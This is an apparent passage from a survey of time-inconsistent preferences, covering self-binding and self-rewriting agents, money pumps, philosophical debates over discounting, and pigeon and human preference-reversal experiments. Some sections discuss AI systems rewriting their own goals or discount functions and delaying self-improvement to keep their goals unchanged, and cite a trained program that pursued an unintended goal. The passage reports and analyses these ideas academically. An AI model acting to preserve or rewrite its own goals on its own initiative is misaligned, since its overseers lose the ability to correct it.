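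A rewritten agent waits if the payment is still due and takes the 16 if it is not. On Monday this is worth 10(1 − p) + 8p, which is more than 8 if there is any chance of payment. If p is 0.3, binding is worth 7, doing nothing 8 and rewriting 9.4. A contract that listed every exception would do equally well, but the more situations the agent might face, the harder it is to write.

Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an agent might bind its later self by making it less intelligent or less well informed. If the weakened self knew what its predecessor wanted and that their aims mostly agreed, it might follow the old instructions rather than trust its own poorer judgement. In our example, Tuesday's self only slightly prefers the 16 to the later 30, which it values at 15. If choosing for itself carries more than a 1 in 16 chance of getting nothing, it does better to obey and wait for the 30.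 The method fails if the earlier self cannot foresee the situations its successor will face, and a weakened agent may make mistakes in matters unrelated to the disagreement.

Controlling what a later self knows is harder if that self can also learn from other sources. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, model a voter who wants to judge a candidate only by policies but expects to be swayed by scandals later. The voter decides now what to find out, for example by adjusting a news feed, but more news may arrive later from a source the voter cannot predict. Kitano and Yanagita prove that avoiding all news of scandals can be a mistake for a voter who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case.

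Suppose the present self gains 1 from approving a candidate with good policies and loses 1 from approving one with bad policies. The later self has the same gains and losses, but also gains 2 if the candidate has a clean image and loses 2 if there is a scandal. The four combinations of policies and image are equally likely. The table shows the present self's expected gain under three plans.

| What the voter finds out now | If no other news arrives | If the worst possible news arrives |
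|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1/3 |
| Only whether the policies are good | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Only whether there is a scandal | 0 | 0 |

A voter who knows only about the policies can still be manipulated, because hints about a scandal can turn the later self against a good candidate, and hints of a clean image can win approval for a bad one. A voter who already knows the facts about the scandal will follow them whatever other news arrives. This protects against the worst case, but the voter does no better than by never approving anyone, and gives up the gain of 1/2 that the voter could expect if no other news arrived.

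The two selves in Kitano and Yanagita's model disagree about which facts should count, and neither discounts the future. An agent with hyperbolic weights could use a similar method if its later choice depended on what it knew. For example, Monday's self might avoid learning where to collect the 16, but this would only weakly bind Tuesday's self if anyone could tell it the location.

An agent may also fear that a rewrite will go wrong. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, makes a related argument about AI systems that could make themselves more capable. A system might try to keep its goals by giving its successor the same objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. But what the system learned to pursue may differ from that formula. Salib cites a program rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the program learned to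 collect every one. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Goals of this kind are spread across billions of numerical parameters, and when Salib wrote, nobody knew how to read them reliably. A system that retrained itself could therefore create a successor with different goals. Salib expects systems to learn first how to recognise this danger, then how to improve themselves, and only later how to make sure a successor shares their goals. If so, they will put off improving themselves for a time.

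Salib's argument concerns gains in ability, but it also bears on time preference. If a program's discount function is a line of code, replacing 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m) is easy and changes nothing else. If its impatience is a habit acquired in training, there is no such line to change, and retraining might alter other goals.

However, a time-inconsistent agent cannot keep its present goals by doing nothing, as Salib's cautious system can. If a sliding agent leaves itself alone, its successor tomorrow will have different preferences, so it has to weigh that risk against the risk of a failed rewrite. In the Monday example, if failure would lose it the whole reward, it should accept up to a 20% chance of failure, since 80% of 10 is 8. If failure might also destroy goals unrelated to the timing of rewards, it should accept only a far lower chance.

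### Putting off the rewrite

An agent that has decided to rewrite itself may still not do it. Suppose it has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The rewrite lowers its utility by 6 on the day it makes the change, perhaps because it has to stop other work, and each day of delay lowers its utility by 4 at some later time. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of tasks with immediate costs applies directly.

If the agent acts today, it counts the full 6. If it acts tomorrow, it counts half of both the 6 and the 4, which makes 5. A naive agent therefore puts the rewrite off, expecting to make it tomorrow. It faces the same comparison every day, so it never acts, and after 30 days it has lost 120 to avoid losing 6.

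A sophisticated agent knows that it may keep postponing the change. It would accept a delay of one day, which costs it 5, but not a delay of two days, which costs half of 6 + 8, or 7. It therefore waits if it expects tomorrow's self to act, but acts today if it expects tomorrow's self to wait another day. Either way, it makes the change on the first or second day and loses at most 4 by delay.

The agent in this example must be naive only about its plan to carry out the rewrite tomorrow, which it trusts itself to keep. It must understand that it will break its other plans, because an agent that expected to keep all its plans would see nothing to gain from a rewrite.

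With these values of β and δ, even the naive agent rewrites itself at once if the cost is below 4, because half of the cost plus half of 4 is then more than the full cost of acting now. A program that can change its discount function in a moment should therefore have little trouble doing so, while one that needs long retraining might postpone the change indefinitely.

An agent would have another reason to delay the rewrite if it had to become patient immediately, because it would then lose today's indulgence as well as the 6. Fixing the weights by date avoids this additional loss.

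The agent might also arrange today for the change to happen tomorrow and pay the 6 then. A sophisticated agent that would otherwise have to act today gains from this, because it counts the cost as 5 instead of 6. The naive agent would refuse if the arrangement itself cost anything, since it expects to make the change tomorrow anyway.

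## Philosophical arguments about whether reflection requires patience

An agent that can rewrite its later selves will make them pursue what it wants now, whether or not it is patient. Philosophers ask whether it should want something else. Many have thought that an agent reflecting on its own discounting will find a mistake in it. Some think the mistake is that other people can exploit the agent's changes of mind. Others think the preference itself is mistaken, because it treats a difference in timing as a reason to care less.

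### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with less than it started with. A trader ran a simple one on the agent that paid to swap 16 on Tuesday for 30 on Wednesday and then paid again to swap back.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, shows how a money pump can drain a whole consumption plan. A naive consumer with logarithmic utility, β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. A trader with no competitors makes the consumer one offer on the first day and another on the second.

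| Units owned | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

The first self gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, so it will accept slightly less in total to have them balanced. The second self gives day 3 only half the weight of day 2, so it will accept a further loss to have them unbalanced. Each self is indifferent to its trade and would prefer it if given a tiny bonus, but the consumer ends up with less on every day.

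The same method extracts less from the hyperbolic consumer with 66 units and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If this consumer owns 36, 20 and 10 units for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the trader can exchange them on Monday for 35.84, 17.92 and 11.95, and then exchange the last two amounts on Tuesday for 19.72 and 9.86. The consumer loses about 0.6 of a unit, or under 1%, compared with almost 6% in Laibson's example. The selves disagree less here, since the weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday falls only from 2/3 to 1/2.

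Both pumps work only on naive agents. A sophisticated consumer in Laibson's example knows that the second self will trade whatever it has until day 2 gets twice as much as day 3, so they see no benefit in an offer to balance the two days. Laibson shows that the cheapest offer this consumer would accept is 3, 2 and 1, which they already own. Since they avoid the pump without changing how they discount, the pump gives an agent a reason to predict its own behaviour, but not to become patient.

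### What competition prevents

A money pump also requires a trader without competitors. If rival traders in Laibson's example exchange units one for one between days, the naive consumer swaps 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then swaps back the next day and loses nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007) generalise this result in *Safety in Markets*. They prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer who adds up utility date by date makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, whatever the consumer believes about their own future behaviour.

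Trading fees weaken this protection, because the naive consumer would pay to swap and pay again to swap back. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that with such costs money pumps are plausible only if agents mispredict their own behaviour.

Competition can still leave even a sophisticated time-inconsistent agent worse off. Suppose the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three periods and can trade one for one between them. Laibson calculates that a sophisticated consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is unchanged, so this is not a money pump, but each of the three selves ranks the result below the original endowment. The first self trades anyway because it foresees that the second self would otherwise turn the last two amounts into 2.33 and 1.17, which the first self likes even less.

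Closing the market would therefore make all three selves better off, which could never happen to an exponential consumer who takes prices as given. This is a more serious objection to time inconsistency than the money pump, because neither foresight nor competition removes the harm. The first self could avoid it by buying a binding contract. Laibson adds that the contract would have to allow for accidents, and that it would fail if somebody later helped the second self to undo it. Fixing the weights by date would also avoid the harm. The harm gives the agent a reason to bind or rewrite its later selves, but it does not determine which discount function the agent should give them.

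### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Suppose a naive agent does meet a monopolist and loses. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, points out that the complaint against this agent cannot simply be that it ends up with less. An exponential discounter may also give up pleasure in a single choice, by taking 5 units now over 10 in a month. The particular problem with a money pump is that each of the agent's selves, by its own weights, would have preferred no trades.

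Critics reply that two people who disagree can suffer the same loss. If two sisters take turns managing a household, the first may pay a fee to swap its oranges for apples, and the second may pay another to swap them back. The household is then poorer, but neither sister has reasoned badly. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view Podgorski discusses, thinks that one person's selves at different times are like the sisters. He holds that rationality concerns only an agent's perspective at one moment, and that the agent's past and future attitudes lie outside that perspective, as other people's do. Hedden and Isaac Levi also argue that being exploited shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent at some time controls all the choices that lead to the exploitation. The victim of a money pump never does, since a self that could decide both trades would accept the first and refuse the second.

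This defence may excuse too much. Economists use a similar money pump against an agent that prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. That pump also takes time, so if each trade belongs to a different agent, it does not show that anyone is irrational either. However, the fruit-lover's preferences conflict at a single moment, while the hyperbolic agent has a consistent ranking on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. People's preferences often change in this way. Podgorski gives the example of somebody who cares most about a career when young and about family later. A trader could exploit this change too, but few people would call it irrational.

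Unlike this person, the hyperbolic agent can work out on Monday exactly how its ranking will change. If it pays for a swap it could have known it would reverse, it has failed to use information it had. Strotz took this view. He saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose selves conflict, but thought a rational person must take the conflict into account.

Richard Pettigrew offers another defence. According to Podgorski, Pettigrew accepts that an exploited agent makes a series of choices that every self regrets, but denies that this condemns the preferences behind them. That would require other preferences that do at least as well in every situation by the standards of all the agent's actual selves. Complete patience fails this test because a patient agent would refuse 5 units now to get 10 in a month, and the present self wants the 5. Weights fixed on Monday also fail, because Tuesday's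 self would object to being made to wait for the 30.

An argument that agents should discount at a constant rate to avoid exploitation has to assume time invariance, as does the argument from consistency. Arif Ahmed defends this assumption by arguing that an agent's patience should not depend on how long it has lived. Podgorski replies that a change in patience may be permissible even if nothing requires it.

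Podgorski also suggests a way to avoid the assumption. An agent that discounts hyperbolically today may be committed to endorsing the same attitude tomorrow, just as Kant thought a person who acts on a principle must be able to endorse everyone's acting on it. The agent would then be endorsing a pattern that makes it exploitable, which would be a fault in its current thinking. It is hard to say what endorsing means here. It cannot mean wanting to have the attitude tomorrow, because an agent that favours today over tomorrow but cares equally about all later days should want its self a year from now to be neutral among the days that remain.

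### Yudkowsky's argument against discount rates

In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued that any non-exponential discount curve sets an agent against its later selves and exposes it to a money pump. The self of 2008 pays a dollar to get one option in 2011 rather than another in 2010, and the self of 2009 pays a dollar to reverse this. He also argued against exponential discounting, because a constant rate of 5% a year would justify saving one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result, or 10^100 people 4,490 years later.

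Yudkowsky concluded that we should not care less about the future merely because it is the future, and compared doing so to racial discrimination. He accepted discounting for inflation, for the return on other investments and for the risk of catastrophe.

The argument leaves out agents that are consistent without discounting at a constant rate. The enormous numbers come from compounding, which consistency does not require. An agent with weights of 1/(1 + 0.05t), with t in years, also starts with a rate of 5% a year, but to save one person from torture today it would accept the torture of at most 6 people a century later, or about 226 people after 4,490 years. If it attaches these weights to fixed dates, nobody can money-pump it. One may still think it wrong to give a person born a century from now a sixth of the weight of a person alive now, but that is a moral objection to any pure time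 preference and does not depend on consistency.

Readers of the essay also questioned its first step. One replied that selves with different goals don't have to fight, because they can bargain or make commitments that a third party enforces. The self of 2008 would also keep its dollar if it expected the self of 2009 to undo the trade. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had asserted a moral discount rate of zero without arguing for it.

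Yudkowsky also applied the 5% rate to the past, where it would imply that saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 was worth burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008. A defender of discounting will say that the rate applies only to the future. Callender (2022) shows in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that an agent who also wants to care less about the past cannot do so consistently. An exponential curve extended backward gives past dates more weight than the present. If concern instead falls in both directions from the present, its peak moves as time passes. On Monday, an agent whose concern halves with each day's distance gives Monday twice the weight of Tuesday, but on Tuesday the same agent gives Monday half the weight of Tuesday.

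This inconsistency does little harm as long as nobody can affect the past. But Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with the argument that an AI that discounted at 5% a year would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend its resources on attempting time travel. One reader replied that a true altruist would also want to spend a great deal on time travel if it could remove the harm caused by delay altogether.

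### Neutrality and the present moment

Temporal neutrality is a more direct reason for patience. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who sees a person's present and future situations from nearly the same distance. Henry Sidgwick thought equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life was central to the ordinary notion of rationality. In David Brink's version, the timing of a benefit or harm matters only to the extent that it affects the value of the whole life. A neutral person may therefore prefer a life that goes from rags to riches over one that goes from riches to rags, since this preference concerns the shape of the life and can stay the same throughout it.

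Callender argues that neutrality, on its most natural reading, permits exponential discounting. Let τ be the present date, so that an exponential agent gives date t a weight of δ^(t − τ). When the agent compares a later date t₂ with an earlier date t₁, only the ratio of their weights matters:

δ^(t₂ − τ) / δ^(t₁ − τ) = δ^(t₂ − t₁)

For an exponential agent, the ratio of the discount factors for two dates, t₁ and t₂, depends on how far apart the dates are, but not on how far away they are from the present, τ. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, the ratio is (1 + t₁ − τ)/(1 + t₂ − τ), which changes as τ advances.

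Callender gives the example of someone who hates cleaning the gutters. With these hyperbolic weights, cleaning them today seems twice as bad as cleaning them tomorrow, but cleaning them in 365 days seems only 0.3% worse than cleaning them in 366. Once 365 days have passed, the first of those two days seems twice as bad as the second. An exponential discounter also prefers to put the job off, but for them the two days differ by the same factor however far away they are.

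Callender therefore distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. An agent that is neutral about an event's position relative to the present is time-consistent, and one that is neutral about the event's calendar date is time-invariant. By Halevy's theorem, an agent with both kinds of neutrality has stationary preferences, which in the standard model means that it discounts exponentially. In a footnote, Callender mentions a stronger kind of neutrality, which also requires that the length of the delay between two rewards not affect the choice between them.

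| Agent | Neutral about the present | Neutral about calendar dates | Neutral about length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, sliding | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, date-fixed | yes | no | no |
| Exponential, at any positive rate | yes | yes | no |
| No discounting | yes | yes | yes |

Consistency arguments support only the first kind of neutrality. Adding the second makes the discount rate constant but doesn't limit its size. The exponential agent with δ = 0.4, which prefers 16 today to 30 tomorrow, satisfies both. Only neutrality about the length of delay requires a discount rate of zero.

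Callender concludes that economists who favour exponential discounting and philosophers who favour neutrality disagree less than they seem to. This holds for the weaker kinds of neutrality, but at least one philosopher, Sidgwick, held a stronger kind. In a passage that Podgorski quotes, Sidgwick wrote that we should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, and the agent with δ = 0.4 has that preference.

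### Whether timing is an arbitrary difference

Neutrality about the length of delay needs a separate premise, and Meghan Sullivan offers one. As Podgorski presents her argument, a rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, and a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. She concludes that a rational agent will ignore whether a pleasure comes soon or late, because that difference is arbitrary.

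Podgorski tests this argument on an imaginary man called Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than one with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. He always ranks the two days the same way, so nobody can exploit him and he never breaks a plan. An agent with date-fixed hyperbolic weights resembles him, since it has a settled preference for some dates over others. If these two are making a mistake, it must be that their preferences are arbitrary.

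Followers of David Hume deny that this is a mistake. They hold that a preference is open to rational criticism if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with other preferences, but that people need no justification for what they basically want. Garfield has no false beliefs and his preferences fit together. Other philosophers hold the milder view that some grounds for a preference count neither for nor against it, and that anyone may have a preference on such grounds.

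A third reply is that Garfield has a reason after all. If it is good for people to get what they want, then avoiding pain on Mondays is good for Garfield because he wants it. Sullivan's argument works only if all three replies fail. Podgorski leaves readers to decide whether Garfield is so clearly irrational that these theories must be wrong, as Parfit concluded about a similar case, or whether the theories are sound and Garfield is merely odd.

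An appeal to self-interest adds little to the case against pure time preference. If rationality required people to prefer whatever is best for them overall, pure time preference would be irrational, but so would sacrificing oneself for a friend or a work of art. If rationality requires only that people give their own interests some weight, they can do so and still care about timing.

Neutrality also conflicts with a preference that few people want to give up. Parfit imagined waking in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either you had a long and painful operation yesterday, or you will have a shorter one later today. Most people would hope they had already had the long one, though this means more pain in total. A person who rejects impatience because timing is arbitrary should by the same reasoning hope for the shorter one. Podgorski looks for a difference between past and future that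 would justify the common preference, and finds none in the main theories of time.

### The authority of the earlier self

If timing can matter to a rational agent, its earlier and later selves may disagree, and it is not obvious why the earlier self should get its way. Strotz compared a person to a family of brothers. The eldest living brother divides the yearly income of an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Every brother cares about all of them, but each assigns his own weights. The brother now in charge might set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or give extra to his favourites while he can. The others have no evident reason to accept his weights over their own.

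Strotz thought it meaningless to say that a consumer's own preferences should decide, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He still proposed, as a practical rule, that people should be free to bind themselves about dates at least a couple of years away, but that one should worry about decisions that bring benefits now and burdens later. He thought a man in 1956 could judge as well as anyone how much his needs in 1960 mattered compared with those in 1970.

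On Monday, a hyperbolic agent might bind Tuesday's self to wait for the 30. This gains nothing for Monday, and the agent acts rather like an umpire between Tuesday and Wednesday. But the agent would also gladly borrow 16 for Monday and bind Tuesday's self to repay 30, because it values that repayment at only 15. With the delays scaled down from years to days, Strotz's rule would favour the first commitment and forbid the second. The date-fixed rewrite allows both, because it gives Monday's self everything it wants.

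Strotz's rule favours patience if the agent discounts hyperbolically. On Monday the agent gives Wednesday 2/3 of the weight it gives Tuesday, but a year earlier it would have given Wednesday 99.7% of Tuesday's weight. The earlier the agent judges, the closer the two weights are to equal. For an exponential discounter, the ratio is the same however early it judges. Even for the hyperbolic agent, the rule depends on the assumption that a self with nothing at stake judges better, and the impatient self could reply that only it knows what the temptation is like.

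Rewriting a later self's time preferences may wrong that self, even though it does not exist yet and will never have the preferences that the rewrite removes. If those facts excused the rewrite, they would also excuse a Monday self that made all its successors work only for Monday's benefit. Strotz thought that the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable". He was also unconvinced by Frank Ramsey's proposal to weight all dates equally. When a fixed stock of goods must be divided among an endless series of generations, equal weights give no best division.

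### Weaker connections to later selves

Parfit suggested a reason to care less about distant selves that does not depend on time alone. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, and that this comes in degrees. If a person has fewer connections with their self forty years from now than with their self next year, it may be rational to care less about the distant one. Podgorski reports that Jeff McMahan and Pettigrew hold similar views, and that many authors regard this as the best defence of discounting.

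The view does not support discounting at a constant rate, however. Ahmed showed this with a model in which several kinds of connection fade at different speeds, so the discount rate falls with delay, as it does for a group whose members discount at different constant rates. If a person keeps forming connections of every kind, each later self will apply the same falling rates from its own present and break its predecessor's plans. The view, if correct, would therefore justify time-inconsistency.

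The connections between a person's present and future selves also don't always weaken with time. Someone who knows that a hormonal disturbance will alter their personality next week but pass by next month is more closely connected to next month's self than to next week's. On Parfit's view, they should care more about the later self, which is not impatience.

It is also doubtful whether a weak connection makes pain matter less. In Podgorski's example, Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will suppress his memories and change his character for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If weak connections justified a large discount, Jekyll should choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation.

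McMahan describes a harder case, in which a twenty-year-old will die within five years unless they take a treatment that gives them about sixty more good years but destroys their memories and character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational, and attributes this doubt to the weak connection between the person now and the later self. Podgorski suspects that most people would take it, and argues that those who refused might be giving special weight to their present projects and the people they now love, which does not require discounting anyone's later pleasure. Podgorski makes the same reply to Pettigrew, who fears that equal concern for all later selves would alienate people from what they now value.

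Parfit's view would also weaken the earlier self's authority over the later one. The more a person's self at sixty resembles someone else, the less reason the younger self has to save for the older one, and the less right it has to make decisions for the older one.

### Caring about future well-being

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that more concern for later selves can cause time inconsistency, though it might seem to be the cure. Suppose you win a trip to Hawaii that takes place in two weeks. In the standard model, the trip already adds to your overall utility, which they call well-being, today and will again next week. They think a person who really looks ahead should care about their well-being at every future date, not only about what they will consume then.

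In a three-day example, let u be the utility of a day's consumption and W be well-being on that day, which includes concern for the days ahead. The agent gives well-being one day later a weight of 1/2 and well-being two days later a weight of 1/4.

W(Wednesday) = u(Wednesday)

W(Tuesday) = u(Tuesday) + ½W(Wednesday)

W(Monday) = u(Monday) + ½W(Tuesday) + ¼W(Wednesday)

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

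W(Monday) = u(Monday) + ½u(Tuesday) + ½u(Wednesday).

On Monday the agent gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight, because Wednesday counts once directly and once as part of Tuesday's well-being. On Tuesday it gives Wednesday only half the weight of Tuesday. Suppose it can have either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 15, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

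This agent discounts well-being geometrically, but its weights on consumption are quasi-hyperbolic with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the same as those of Laibson's exploited consumer. More generally, if an agent gives well-being t periods later a weight of γα^t, its weights on consumption are quasi-hyperbolic with β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = α(1 + γ). Galperti and Strulovici interpret γ as how vividly the agent imagines its future well-being, and they suggest that more vivid images of the future could reduce present bias. For example, raising γ from 1 to 3 would raise β from 1/2 to 3/4.

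Galperti and Strulovici prove that an agent of this kind is time-consistent only if it doesn't care directly about well-being beyond the next period. In the example, Monday's self would have to ignore the term ¼W(Wednesday), which would make the agent an exponential discounter with δ = 1/2. That agent cares about Wednesday only because Tuesday's self will. Galperti and Strulovici see no reason for it to be so indifferent to its later selves. If they are right, an exponential discounter that thought harder about its future might start to break its plans.

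One can resist the argument by refusing to count Wednesday twice. Galperti and Strulovici do not rely on pleasant feelings of anticipation, so Wednesday's consumption can raise Tuesday's well-being without making Tuesday more enjoyable. Counting Wednesday again for this reason is like giving a child's happiness extra weight because the child's parents also care about it. Someone who thinks only the quality of each day's experience matters can count each day once, with equal weight, and never change their mind.

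The inconsistency also depends on ignoring the past. By Tuesday, Monday's well-being is over, and the agent no longer considers how its choice bears on it. Suppose that each self instead tried to maximise the sum of all three days' well-being, including days already past. Every self would then have the same aim:

u(Monday) + 1.5u(Tuesday) + 2u(Wednesday).

This agent would keep its plans, and it would delay a treat as long as possible because a later treat adds to well-being on more days. Its discount rate is negative, at −33% from Monday to Tuesday and −25% from Tuesday to Wednesday.

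## Laboratory experiments on preference reversals in animals and people

Precommitment is useful to animals and people only if their preferences really reverse. Psychologists first looked for reversals in pigeons, which will peck keys for food on thousands of trials.

### Pigeons that give up an option

In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons a choice between two seconds of immediate access to grain and four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate amount. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a wait of T seconds, one key led to the same two options and the other led only to the larger, delayed amount. When T was short, the pigeons chose the first key and then took the smaller amount. When T was long, they chose the key that led only to the larger amount.

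Hyperbolic discounting predicts this switch. If a pigeon values grain in proportion to the seconds of access, then at the earlier choice the smaller amount is worth 2/(1 + kT) and the larger 4/(1 + k(T + 4)). The larger is worth more when T exceeds 4 − 1/k. With k = 1 per second, the pigeon should give up the option of taking the smaller amount if the wait is longer than three seconds. An exponential discounter that took the smaller amount at the later choice would not give it up in advance, however long the wait.

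George Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974) tested whether birds would learn to do something solely to remove a temptation. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a lit key, or more food later if it left the key alone. Most of the ten birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking this key prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked it, and so forced themselves to wait. They did not peck it when doing so left the later temptation in place, so they were not simply attracted to the colour. Ainslie later stressed in *Annotated Bibliography* that only a minority of birds learned to commit themselves, but that their learning was robust.

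Animals will also bind themselves to accept something unpleasant early. In a 1983 experiment by Deluty and colleagues, rats tended to choose a large delayed shock over a smaller one that came sooner. When they could commit to a shock a few seconds before the trial began, they often chose the smaller one. The rats' choices resemble those of O'Donoghue and Rabin's worker, who puts off an unpleasant job when the day arrives.

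Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, point out that an animal could learn to precommit through reinforcement alone, without foreseeing its own weakness. The bird needs to learn only that an early peck leads to a large reward some seconds later, and that not pecking leads to a small reward slightly sooner. If the bird discounts hyperbolically, the large reward has more value than the small one at the moment of the early peck, so it strengthens the habit of pecking.

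An ordinary reinforcement-learning program could not learn this habit, because it discounts at a constant rate. Kurth-Nelson and Redish examined four programs designed to discount hyperbolically, and only one could precommit. That program runs many exponential learners in parallel, each with its own discount rate and estimates, and chooses by the average of those estimates. Its discount curve is therefore like that of Jackson and Yariv's group of people with different constant rates. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish wrote, it was unknown whether precommitment in people depends on insight into their own impulsiveness.

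Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model may also help explain why most of Ainslie's birds never learned to commit. Suppose a person will choose between $100 at once and $150 a day later, and can commit to waiting for the $150 six days before the choice. With k = 1 per day, the $100 is then worth about $14 and the $150 about $19, so the person should commit. Kurth-Nelson and Redish used the measured discount curves of two people whose best-fitting values of k were both close to 1 per day, and predicted that one would choose to commit and the other would avoid it. The predictions differed because precommitment depends on small differences in the tail of the curve that a single value of k does not capture.

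A commitment that penalises a later choice without preventing it can fail if the penalty does not always outweigh the temptation. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), Green and Rachlin let pigeons choose a path on which taking the smaller reward led to punishment. The birds could still take that reward, and occasionally did, which left them worse off than if they had never committed themselves.

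### Watching the preference reverse

Ainslie's finding that birds would commit themselves in advance implied that a temptation gained value as it came closer, but he had not measured the change. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, measured it in six pigeons. Pecking one key brought two seconds of food after a delay of D seconds, and pecking the other brought four seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so taking the smaller amount did not bring the next trial sooner. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months, with D ranging from 0.01 to 12 seconds.

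All six birds preferred the smaller amount when D was 0.01 seconds, and all six switched to the larger one at some point as D increased to 8 seconds. The simple hyperbolic formula predicts a switch at D = 4 − 1/k seconds, which is always below four. A bird that switched at a D above four seconds must have valued four seconds of food less than twice as much as two seconds, or had a discount curve of a different shape.

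When Ainslie and Herrnstein reduced D to 0.01 seconds again, four birds went back to choosing the smaller amount on almost every trial. The other two continued to wait for the larger one every time. Either their time preference had changed during the months of waiting or they had formed a habit of pecking one key, and the experiment does not show which.

Leonard Green and three co-workers found a similar reversal in 1981 with pigeons that chose between two and six seconds of access to grain. When the smaller amount came after two seconds and the larger after six, the pigeons took the smaller amount on nearly every trial and so lost about two thirds of the food they could have had. When the experimenters added 18 seconds to both delays, the birds chose the larger amount on more than 80% of trials.

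Delaying food can help pigeons choose better, even in a task that does not at first seem to involve patience. Zentall, Case and Berry (2016), in *Early commitment facilitates optimal choice by pigeons*, gave eight pigeons a choice between two coloured keys that each brought the same amount of food. Only a bird that chose one particular colour could then also have the food from the other key. Four birds received the first food immediately after choosing, and four received it 20 seconds later. Over the last five of 40 sessions, the birds that had to wait chose the better colour 86% of the time, and the others chose it 40% of the time.

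Zentall and colleagues explain the difference by comparing delays. If the first food comes after about one second and the second after about four, the second seems much further away. Adding a 20-second wait makes the delays about 21 and 24 seconds, which are nearly equal. The researchers describe the early choice as a commitment, but the birds could still switch keys during the wait. The birds did so about three times in a session of ten trials, mostly to correct a wrong choice. The delay therefore seems to have helped even though it didn't bind the birds to their first choice.

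A pigeon's apparent patience also depends on how the experimenter arranges the choice. In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) gave six pigeons a choice between two portions of food after 5 to 55 seconds and four portions after 60 seconds. When both options appeared together, the birds preferred the two portions. In a second version, the birds first received two portions and could then stay for two more, and they preferred to stay. In a third, staying brought the smaller, sooner reward, and the birds still preferred to stay, even when staying took more effort. Gomes-Ng and colleagues conclude that pigeons have a bias towards staying, which could look like patience in the second version and impatience in the third. A discount function fitted to one task may therefore predict a bird's choices poorly in another.

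### People who answer at one sitting

Most experiments on people have used questions about money. In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), the economist Richard Thaler asked students to imagine they had won a prize and to say how much they would need to be paid later to make waiting as attractive as taking it now. For a prize of $15, the median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19% over the whole of each wait. The implied annual rate is about 100% between the end of the first month and the end of the first year, and under 8% over the next nine years.

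All three of Thaler's intervals began on the same day, so a longer delay always meant a longer interval. In *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001), Daniel Read separated the two by comparing people's discounting over a two-year interval with their discounting over the three eight-month intervals that made it up. People discounted more in total over the three short intervals than over the single long one, but their discount rate did not fall from the first short interval to the last. People can therefore give answers like those Thaler collected because they pay too little attention to the length of an interval, even if they are no more impatient about the near future than about the distant one.

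A better test keeps the interval between the two rewards fixed and moves both further away, as Ainslie and Herrnstein did with pigeons. In *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes*, Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) asked people to choose between a smaller and a larger hypothetical sum, then added the same delay to both. People tended to switch from the smaller sum to the larger as the added delay grew. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) used real rewards in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*. Of their 36 subjects, 34 switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter.

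These experiments show that people's preferences at one moment are not stationary, but no participant made a plan and then abandoned it. Researchers usually collect all the answers in one session because bringing people back is expensive and some never return. To predict from those answers that anyone will later change their mind, researchers have to assume time invariance, one of Halevy's three properties.

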